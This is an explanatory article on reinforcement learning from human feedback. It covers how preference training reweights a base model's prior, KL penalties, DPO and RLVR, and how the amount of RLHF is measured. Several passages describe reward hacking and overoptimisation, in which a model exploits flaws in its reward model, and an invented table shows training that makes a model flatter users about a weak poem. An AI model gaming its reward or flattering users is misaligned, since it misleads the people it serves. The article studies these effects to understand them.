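# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and how much it shapes model behaviour beyond pretraining

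## What is RLHF, and what does it start from?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI model on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it mostly on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People compare answers to the same request, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. RLHF starts from a model that has already learned to predict text and can write fluently, so measuring its effect requires knowing how that model behaved beforehand.

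### The base model

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. In pretraining, developers feed the model text from the web, books and computer code, and adjust its parameters (the numbers inside it) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Pretraining usually uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in *Lecture 1* of a course on RLHF.

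Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned to imitate text of every sort, whatever the writer's purpose. On a web page, a question may be followed by its answer, by more quiz questions, or by a complaint that it has already been asked, and a base model gives some probability to each. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy.

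A base model defines a probability distribution over every possible continuation of a prompt, where the probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This distribution is the pretrained prior, the starting point that later training adjusts. Suppose a base model gives a direct answer to some question with a probability of 20 per cent. Training that raises the figure to 99 per cent changes the model's behaviour a great deal, but the base model could already produce that answer. It is much harder to train a model to produce a continuation with a prior probability of one in a billion.

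Lambert illustrates the effect of later training by giving two models the same unfinished sentence, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, begins with "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush" and runs on through topics including John McCain, a deadline under a gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained from that base model, answers in two sentences that Bush was the president in 2006 and that he served two terms, from January 2001 to January 2009. Both continuations begin with "George W. Bush", so the base model could already produce the fact. After further training, the model stated it in a complete sentence, added one relevant detail and stopped.

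### The InstructGPT recipe

RLHF was first developed on Atari games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) looked for a way to train programs on goals that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula. They showed people pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a program playing a game or controlling a robot, and asked which clip was better. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions became the reward for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error towards a higher reward. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Researchers applied the method to language models in 2019 and to summarising in 2020. In 2022 OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions, and later that year for ChatGPT.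 In its announcement of ChatGPT, which Lambert quotes, OpenAI said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

The InstructGPT recipe became the standard account of RLHF. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, and hired about 40 contractors as labellers. The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers. The labellers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, some of which they had made up and some of which customers had typed into earlier versions of the model. GPT-3 then learned to predict these answers token by token. SFT uses the same training objective as pretraining and changes only the data, so that every text is a request followed by the kind of answer the developers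 want.

The second step produced the reward model, which scores how good an answer is. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, over a set of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. To turn comparisons into scores, Ouyang and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a labeller prefers A is

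P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73 per cent chance of being chosen. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a three-point lead gives A 95 per cent. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to both scores changes nothing. Chess ratings work in much the same way, a comparison Christiano and colleagues also make. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the labeller's choice. With scores of 2 and 1, this loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more than an expected one.

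These scores are based on noisy judgements, since the labellers agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on data from four-fifths of the labellers, the models correctly predicted 69.6 per cent of the remaining labellers' choices. The team also says that the procedure mostly captures the preferences of its own labellers and researchers, which are narrower than "human values".

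In the third step, reinforcement learning, the SFT model wrote answers to about 31,000 customer prompts, and the reward model, rather than a person, gave each complete answer a single score. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusted the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty discouraged the model from moving away from the original SFT model, which serves as the reference model here. RLHF also depends on its starting point because the model trains on its own answers. If the model practically never writes a certain answer, that answer never receives a score, so the reward cannot reinforce it directly.

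Labellers preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which is the same size, 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3. Both results measure the combined effect of SFT and RLHF. Some of the gain was available without further training, because the 85 per cent fell to 71 when Ouyang and colleagues put a few well-chosen examples in front of GPT-3's prompt. From least to most preferred, the models were plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with the examples, the SFT model and the model with RLHF. So in 2022 the reinforcement learning step added something that labellers valued over SFT alone.

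### The pipeline in 2026

Developers have since added stages before and after RLHF. Post-training is the general name for everything after pretraining, and Ai2's Olmo 3 offers one of the fullest public records of it, because the institute released the data and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) for every stage. The first added stage, called "midtraining", comes before post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a midtraining stage of 100 billion tokens, which follows up to 5.9 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining. The data included instructions with answers, taken from the SFT data for Tülu 3, and worked reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini had generated. During this stage, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on a group of mathematics tests rose from 23.5 to 59.8.

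A base model can already show the effects of post-training. GPT-3 learned from text that people had mostly written for one another, but Olmo 3's base model already has the manner of an assistant, which it learned partly from another company's post-trained models. If a recent base model answers a question politely, it may have learned that politeness from a model that had already been post-trained.

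SFT comes next, on a far larger scale than in 2022. Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.3 million examples for the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering. Many of those examples include reasoning generated by other models.

Then comes preference training, for which many open models use a shortcut. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the loss is

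loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(w) / p₀(w)) − log(p(l) / p₀(l))])

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability under the reference model, β is a constant that controls how close the two models stay, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the preferred answer by a larger factor than that of the rejected one. The change in log-probability replaces the reward score. DPO usually trains on a fixed set of answers, whereas RLHF scores new ones as the model changes. Lambert estimates that DPO reaches 80 per cent or more of the final performance at much lower cost, and judges that reinforcement learning generally performs better, though the evidence is mixed.

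Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. For example, a model asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20 earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs tests. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 made RLVR the central method for training models to reason. According to Lambert, some 2026 recipes first train specialist models (nine for Kimi K3, and more than ten each for Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4), then train a single final model to reproduce the specialists' skills.

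The feedback in RLHF does not always come from humans. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model picks which of two answers better fits a written principle, and these choices replace human comparisons. Other developers use an AI judge to score answers against a list of criteria written for each prompt. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human comparisons are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI comparisons are consistent but carry the judge's biases into the model being trained. Companies still use human data and treat them as a competitive advantage. But a chatbot's personality, the trait users might most readily credit to human feedback, can be trained without human comparisons. Anthropic added "character training" with Claude 3 in 2024. Amanda Askell, who worked on it, described a procedure in which the model writes relevant queries, answers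 them, and ranks its answers by how well they fit a list of desired traits. Researchers write the traits and check the results.

### Two meanings of "RLHF"

In the narrow sense, RLHF means training a reward model on human comparisons and then using reinforcement learning to optimise a language model against it. In the loose sense, the term also covers DPO, AI feedback and often all of post-training. The loose usage dates from 2023, when RLHF was the best-known part of post-training. Lambert's textbook mixes the two senses when it presents Tülu 3 405B as a model trained with RLHF "and other post-training tools", since that model's preference stage used DPO.

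The ambiguity matters because the commonest experiment in this field compares a base model with its instruct model, the finished, post-trained version. Any difference between them is the sum of all the stages, and the stages can pull in opposite directions. Ettinger and colleagues report scores for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model after each stage:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | After longer RLVR |
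|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat answers, rated by an AI judge) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |

On the chat test, DPO added more than nine points, and the later reinforcement learning removed them all. Someone who compared only the first and last columns would conclude that preference training had done nothing for chat. They would also credit it with the ten-point gain on exact instructions, when it had actually lowered that score.

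Checkpoints from each training stage allow a finer comparison. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of how models adapt to a user's variety of language, uses such checkpoints from OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, at sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, compares a base, an SFT and an "aligned" checkpoint in each of seven model families. DPO produced the aligned checkpoint in at least four of the seven. Much of the open evidence that separates the stages is therefore about DPO, and it applies to RLHF in the narrow sense only to the extent that the two methods have similar effects.

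Whichever method a developer uses, it might change three things in a model: its tendencies, its knowledge and its abilities. Tendencies are what the model usually does when several continuations are open to it, such as whether it answers or asks another question, agrees or objects, hedges or sounds certain. Knowledge includes facts such as that Bush was president in 2006. Abilities are the tasks the model can do at all, such as solving a competition problem or writing a program that runs. Lambert's view that post-training mainly draws out what the base model already contains is about knowledge and abilities, and Lambert now limits it to lighter recipes. The three need different tests, because a model may still hold a fact it has stopped stating, or solve a problem on the fiftieth attempt after failing on the first.

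## How strongly does the training objective hold a model to its prior?

Unconstrained reinforcement learning would push a language model towards whichever answer the reward model scores highest, even if the language model rarely gave that answer before. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward for moving away from the reference model. The optimum of this penalised objective is exactly the reference model's distribution with each answer reweighted according to its reward. In theory, the penalty's coefficient alone determines how much of the prior survives. Real training runs depart from this optimum in several ways, some of which keep the model closer to its prior than the penalty alone would.

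### The objective and its solution

Take a single prompt. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the reference model gives to an answer y, p(y) the probability under the model in training, and r(y) the reward. RLHF looks for the distribution p that maximises

average reward − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

where the average runs over the answers that the model in training writes. The KL divergence measures how far p has moved from p₀:

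KL(p ‖ p₀) = sum over all answers of p(y) × ln(p(y) / p₀(y))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when the two distributions agree. If the new model always gives an answer that the reference model gave 1 per cent of the time, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. The constant β sets how many points of reward are subtracted for each nat. Programs estimate the divergence by sampling answers and comparing their log-probabilities under the two models, as Lambert explains. Because the samples come from the new model, the penalty is heavy when that model adopts an answer that used to be rare, and much lighter when it drops one that used to be common.

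The solution takes a few lines of calculus, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short version. Differentiate the objective with respect to the probability of each answer, add a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to one, and set the result to zero:

r(y) − β × (ln(p(y) / p₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranged, ln p(y) equals ln p₀(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials gives the optimum, p*:

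p*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Dividing by Z, the sum of p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, makes the probabilities add up to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that only p* maximizes the objective. The objective equals β × (ln Z − KL(p ‖ p*)), and the divergence KL(p ‖ p*) is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*.

DPO comes from solving the same equation for the reward instead of the probability. The reward of an answer is then β × ln(p*(y) / p₀(y)) plus a term in Z. This term cancels in the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and the DPO loss uses that difference. DPO therefore targets the same optimum as RLHF.

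### Training as Bayesian updating

The solution has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior belief by the weight of new evidence to give an updated belief, the posterior. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and p* as the posterior. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1, the optimum is the distribution you would get by sampling from the reference model and keeping only the inoffensive texts. Two answers with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had before training.

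On this view the KL penalty is essential to the method. Without it, the best distribution puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Korbak and colleagues point out that maximising reward alone had made models less fluent and more repetitive in tasks from translation to dialogue, whereas methods that matched a target distribution without reinforcement learning had worked about as well as RLHF. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. They acknowledge that the theory does not explain why reward in Anthropic's early RLHF runs rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and that it gives little help in choosing β.

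The Bayesian reading assumes that β is above zero, that training reaches the optimum, and that the network can represent that optimum. It also doesn't settle which model supplies the prior. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes the prior as the base model. But the reference model is usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) states and Lambert confirms for 2026. The penalty therefore keeps the model close to the SFT model during RLHF, while SFT ordinarily has no such penalty for moving away from the base model. If SFT has already cut an answer's probability from 20 per cent to 0.02 per cent, 0.02 per cent is the prior for RLHF. InstructGPT's developers also tied the model to pretraining by adding a reward for predicting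 ordinary pretraining text, to repair losses on public language tests.

### A worked example

Suppose the reference model has only three answers to a prompt. It gives A nine times out of ten, and the reward model likes C best. The equation then gives these probabilities for three values of β:

| Answer | Reward | Prior | β = 5 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 90% | 85.2% | 42.6% | 2.5% |
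| B | 2 | 9% | 12.7% | 31.5% | 13.8% |
| C | 4 | 1% | 2.1% | 25.9% | 83.7% |

At β = 5, the model has moved 0.01 nats from its prior and would look unchanged to most users. At β = 1, it has moved 0.9 nats, and A is still the most common answer even though it has the lowest reward. At β = 0.5, it has moved 3.7 nats, and C has become the most common answer.

Dividing the equation for one answer by the equation for another removes Z and leaves a simple rule for the odds between them:

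ln(p*(C) / p*(A)) = ln(p₀(C) / p₀(A)) + (r(C) − r(A)) / β

Training shifts the log-odds between two answers by their difference in reward divided by β. C starts out 90 times less likely than A, and ln 90 is about 4.5, so if C's reward is 4 higher, the two become equally likely when β is about 0.89. An answer that starts out a billion times less likely than another needs a reward 20.7β higher to become equally likely, because ln 1,000,000,000 is about 20.7.

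Whether 20.7β is a large lead depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling both the rewards and β changes nothing, so a published value of β means little without the spread of the scores. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula and β is 0.1, the required lead is 2.07 points, which means labellers prefer the answer 89 per cent of the time. With a small β, then, a fairly ordinary preference is enough to overcome a billionfold disadvantage. A modest change per token can also produce a factor this large, since a 200-token answer becomes a billion times more likely if each of its tokens becomes 11 per cent more likely.

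### Where practice departs from the equation

The equation reweights every possible answer, whereas reinforcement learning scores only the answers the model writes. If a run samples a million answers to a prompt, a one-in-a-billion answer has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing. The prior is therefore both a term in the equation and the source of the answers that get scored. In sampling, the combined probability of all the answers that show a given behaviour, such as declining a request or admitting a mistake, usually matters more than the probability of one exact string.

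In many cases, training also stops well before the optimum, and the stopping point then limits how far the model moves from its prior as much as β does. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often adjust β during the run to keep the KL divergence near a target, which means they choose the distance directly and set β to whatever value produces it.

Some recipes have no KL penalty. Lambert lists Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1 among the reasoning models whose developers removed it, because their runs were longer and a program that checks answers is harder to exploit than a reward model. These models were trained with RLVR, whereas the KL penalty was still the usual restraint in RLHF in 2026. A model trained without the penalty may still stay close to its starting point. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which reinforcement learning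 tended to find the high-reward solutions closest to the original model. They attributed this to the model learning from its own answers, which it was already fairly likely to give.

The network may also be unable to represent the optimum. Dymetman analyses the case where a program marks answers right or wrong. As β shrinks, the optimum approaches the base model restricted to correct answers, with their relative probabilities intact. In a toy case with five possible answers, of which three are correct and have priors of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, the optimum approaches 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Suppose the network can reach only two distributions. The first stays close to these proportions but is right 93 per cent of the time, while the second puts 88 per cent of its probability on a single answer and is right 98 per cent of the time. With β small enough, the objective favours the second. Lowering β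 can therefore destroy parts of the prior that the optimum would have preserved.

A stronger penalty only partly prevents a model from losing variety. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, tracked the KL divergence between the trained model p and the reference model p₀ in both directions. Raising the penalty weight β sharply reduced KL(p ‖ p₀), the quantity being penalised. KL(p₀ ‖ p), which is large when the trained model has abandoned behaviours of the reference model, fell much more slowly. A model with a small reported KL divergence can therefore still have lost variety.

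### Experiments that change the prior

If sampling is the bottleneck, raising or lowering the prior probability of a behaviour should decide whether reinforcement learning finds it. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this with an arbitrary target, the film line that begins "life is like a box of chocolates". They took four of Alibaba's Qwen models and made two altered copies of each. One copy went through fine-tuning on a mixture of film quotations in which the target made up 20 per cent, which raised its probability. The other went through the opposite training, which pushed the probability to nearly zero. All the copies then received reinforcement learning with a reward for producing the line and nothing for a near miss. The figures show how often each model produced it, over 10,000 samples:

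| Model | Unaltered, before | Unaltered, after | Raised prior, before | Raised prior, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

Every copy with a lowered prior stayed at zero. Among the unaltered models, the one that started at 3.5 per cent plateaued for about 40 training steps and then learned the line almost perfectly, while those that started below half a per cent made little or no progress. The largest model failed completely, so size did not make up for a low prior. The table does not establish a precise threshold because the models also differ in other ways, but the comparison between copies of the same model avoids this problem.

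The reward matters as well as the prior. When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit based on how many characters separated an answer from the target, Qwen3-1.7B's score rose from 0.48 to 48.8 per cent. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a competition problem that it had solved in 3.9 per cent of 128 attempts before training. Its success rate rose to 10.2 per cent when only the right answer was rewarded, and to 92.2 per cent when a larger model gave credit for each of five steps towards the solution.

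Clay and colleagues conclude that a detailed reward can teach behaviours with a vanishingly small prior, but their results support a narrower claim, because both successes began from a measurable success rate. Qwen3-8B never produced the film line before training and never learned it with partial credit. On the competition problem, the copy with a lowered prior earned increasing partial credit but never reached the answer. One quotation and one problem are too little evidence to settle whether such training can add an ability that a model lacks altogether.

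These toy tasks had checkable answers, so they are evidence about RLVR. In RLHF, a reward model gives every complete answer a graded score, which is closer to partial credit than to a pass or fail. RLHF may therefore be able to move a model gradually towards a rare behaviour, but only if the scores rise along the way.

Clay and colleagues also trained models with random numbers as rewards. No answer then has a higher expected reward than another, so the equation predicts that the model will stay as it was, but the models changed. With 10,000 varied prompts, the SFT version of Olmo 3 lost its abilities in all areas after about 400 steps. With 100 mathematics prompts, its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 86 to about 32 per cent, while its general knowledge barely changed. A Qwen model trained for mathematics improved under similar treatment. Clay and colleagues attribute these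 results to common answers turning up more often and so collecting more accidental rewards, which strengthens whatever habit the model already has on those prompts, good or bad.

### The cost of moving too far

A weaker hold on the prior can do harm because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, trained on a limited number of comparisons. With enough optimisation, the model being trained finds answers that score well but that people would not prefer. This is overoptimisation, an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

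Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements on GPT-3-style models that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so their results isolate the optimisation step. Because human judgements were too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and trained smaller reward models on those labels. When they trained a language model against one of the smaller reward models, its score from that model kept rising, while its score from the 6-billion-parameter model rose, peaked and then fell.

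They compared reinforcement learning with a simpler method, best-of-n, which involves no further training of the language model: it writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence of this procedure has a formula of its own,

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from ranking all possible answers from 0 to 1 by score. Picking the best of n multiplies the probability density at rank u by n × u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of that factor over the chosen answers gives the formula. For n = 16 it comes to 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. Best-of-n also stays close to the prior in another sense, because it can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was under the prior.

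With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b as constants fitted separately for each method, the gain in true reward was

best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve on values of n up to 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. A larger language model gained less from optimization but peaked at almost the same KL distance. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, which is one reason KL is only one of several measures of how much RLHF a model has had.

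Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty did not raise the true reward a model achieved at a given distance from its starting point. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. This suggests that it controls how far a model moves but does not make it move in a better direction. Gao and colleagues warned that the finding might depend on their training settings, and Lambert's textbook takes the opposite view, that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given distance.

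The rise and fall itself has held up better. Rafailov and colleagues found it in 2024 with DPO and two related methods, on models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters trained to summarise Reddit posts. When β let the model move far from its prior, quality often peaked within the first quarter of the data and then declined. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes the pattern as consistent across training methods and model sizes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that the penalty cannot fix the problem when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few answers receive scores that are far too high. An answer's weight in the equation grows exponentially with its score, so a large enough error outweighs any prior.

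How far a model should move depends on how much the developers know about people's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September, put this into a formula. If M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted KL divergence, s the spread of true rewards and p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, then the gain in true reward can be no greater than

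s × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. When K is small, the model can't move far enough to make full use of what the reward model learned from the comparisons. When K is large, the comparisons contain too little information to guide further movement, which brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation. The sensible budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. If p is 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit by about 37 per cent.

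The proof assumes that the true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve, which does not hold for real answers. Aouad and colleagues therefore tested the predicted growth on data, with up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for the true reward. For their smallest reward model, the square root of ln M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gain, against 80.3 per cent for the square root of M. Plain ln M explained 99.0 per cent, so the evidence for the logarithm is stronger than the evidence for taking its square root. The tests used best-of-n and a direct calculation of the optimum p* from 8,192 sampled answers per prompt. They started from an instruct model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and involved no human raters or reinforcement learning.

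If the bound carries over to real training, it limits how far human comparisons can justify moving a model from its prior. With 300,000 comparisons and p at its maximum of 1, the bound stops rising at 13.3 nats. Making a one-in-a-billion answer nearly certain takes 20.7 nats. Because K is an average over prompts, a developer could still make such a change on a few prompts within that limit, but not across prompts in general.

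## How is the amount of RLHF measured, and does more of it change behaviour further?

RLHF has no standard unit. Researchers and developers use at least six measures: the number of human comparisons, the number of training steps, the computing power used, the KL divergence from the reference model, the change in the parameters and the change in behaviour. These measures often give conflicting results, so "more RLHF" does not refer to a single quantity. When researchers increased the number of steps within a single run, some behaviours grew stronger, some hardly changed, and some improved before they got worse.

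### Comparisons, steps and distance

The number of human comparisons used to train a reward model is a poor measure of how much RLHF the language model received, because a developer can train a reward model once and then run reinforcement learning against it for ten steps or ten thousand. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage post-training recipe that a team at Amazon used on GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open-weight base model with 106 billion parameters. RLHF is the last stage, but the team collected no new human judgements, so a count of new comparisons would put the amount of RLHF at zero. An existing open reward model scored the answers, and the team trained on only the prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of about 112,000 comparisons.

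Training steps vary in size, although counting them seems more direct. In the RLHF stage of Rufus-Air, each iteration sampled five answers to each of 768 prompts and then updated the parameters twice. Amazon's team chose the checkpoint from iteration 29 as the finished model, after 58 updates and about 111,000 scored answers. Each step in the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek R1 used 16 answers to each of 32 prompts, so one Rufus-Air iteration scored as many answers as seven and a half R1 steps. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, also matters. Rufus-Air used a rate of 0.000001 for RLHF and began SFT at a rate fifty times higher.

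KL divergence measures how far the model's answers have moved from a reference model's, regardless of the number of training steps. It does not measure the direction of the change, and it depends on which reference model is used. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps. A low KL divergence at the end of such a run does not mean that the model has stayed close to where it began.

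An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge. A user asks for an opinion on a weak poem. The reference model answers honestly 90% of the time and flatters the user 10% of the time. Four developers each train this model for 1,000 steps. Runs A, B and C reach the optimum, where the log-odds between the two answers have shifted by the difference in reward divided by β. Run D's learning rate is so low that the log-odds have moved only a tenth of the way to the optimum.

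| Run | Reward lead of the flattering answer | β | Flattering answers after training | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 23% | 0.07 nats |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 94% | 1.96 nats |
| C | −1 | 0.2 | 0.07% | 0.10 nats |
| D | 1 | 0.2 | 15% | 0.01 nats |

All the runs have the same number of steps, but run B's KL divergence is about 27 times run A's, and its model flatters almost every time. Runs A and C have similar KL divergences but opposite results, because run C's reward model gives honest answers higher scores. A fifth developer could copy run B's settings but train only on prompts about computer code. The effect on answers about poems would depend on how the model generalises, which the equation does not predict.

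The choice of prompts affected the results in Rufus-Air. When Chang and colleagues used HH-RLHF prompts without filtering out defective examples, coding and instruction following got noticeably worse. With prompts from another dataset, HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following declined. The final run, on filtered HH-RLHF prompts, changed the scores the team monitored for mathematics and following exact instructions by at most 1.3 points. It also raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard v2, where an AI judge compares its answers with those of an early GPT-4 model, from 83.1 to 89.1 per cent on hard prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 per cent on creative writing. These figures compare the checkpoints immediately before and after the stage, so they isolate the effect of reinforcement learning against a reward model from that of the rest of post-training.

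### Compute

Computing power is easier to compare across developers, but the published figures usually cover all reinforcement learning, whatever the source of the reward. In DeepSeek's unusually detailed account, Guo and colleagues list 101,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip) for R1-Zero, a model made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. They add 5,000 for creating SFT data and 41,000 for R1 itself, for a total of 147,000.

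Both models were trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* puts the base model's pretraining at about 2.66 million GPU-hours, and Willison's *DeepSeek v3* gives 2.79 million for all of DeepSeek-V3's training. The 147,000 hours for the two models together are a little over 5 per cent of either figure, and R1's own 41,000 hours are about 1.5 per cent of the pretraining.

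Only a small part of those hours can have been RLHF. The second of R1's two reinforcement learning stages used rewards from preference models only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps. Even if that stage had used all 41,000 hours, spread evenly across its steps, those 400 steps would have taken less than 10,000 hours, or under 0.4 per cent of pretraining. Most of the other rewards came from programs that check answers, so most of R1's reinforcement learning was RLVR.

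A small share of compute can still have a large effect. Guo and colleagues give scores after each of R1's training stages:

| Stage just completed | AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | ArenaHard (chat) | AIME 2024 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First SFT | 50.1 | 77.0 | 59.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 55.8 | 73.2 | 74.0 |
| Second SFT | 62.1 | 75.6 | 78.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with mixed rewards | 87.6 | 92.3 | 79.8 |

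The reasoning stage added 15 points in mathematics, but raised the score on one chat test and lowered it on the other. The last stage added 25.5 and 16.7 points on the chat tests and less than two in mathematics. This was the stage with preference rewards, which it used in its final 400 steps. The comparison covers all 1,700 steps of the stage, so it does not show that those rewards produced the whole gain.

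Later open recipes have added more RLVR. Ai2, for example, made Olmo 3.1 by extending the RLVR run of its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model. Rufus-Air has six reinforcement learning stages before RLHF, for reasoning, coding, instruction following and three kinds of tool use. Most of these stages rely on programs that check results, and some on AI judges. The RLHF stage ran on eight machines, plus one for the reward model. SFT used the most compute of the stages that Chang and colleagues could account for. It ran on 64 machines with eight GPUs each for about 13 days, or roughly 160,000 GPU-hours, which is more than DeepSeek's total for R1-Zero and R1, though on a different chip.

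The leading closed laboratories rarely publish such breakdowns, so open recipes are the best available guide to the growth of reinforcement learning. Most of the growth in these recipes is in RLVR rather than RLHF. Their developers also had reason to keep RLHF short, because longer training risked reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward model. Guo and colleagues limited the preference rewards to 400 steps for this reason, and Amazon's team put RLHF last to leave less time for reward hacking. A model with ten times the reinforcement learning compute of another may therefore have had no more RLHF.

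### Changes in the parameters

Two studies from 2025 appear to contradict each other about how many parameters reinforcement learning changes. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public checkpoints of ten models from before and after reinforcement learning, and found that 68.5 to 96 per cent of parameters had not changed. SFT left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, December 2025) reported that about 98 per cent of parameters had changed in versions of Qwen3-14B after either SFT or reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning in that study was RLVR on mathematics, for 140 steps with no KL penalty.

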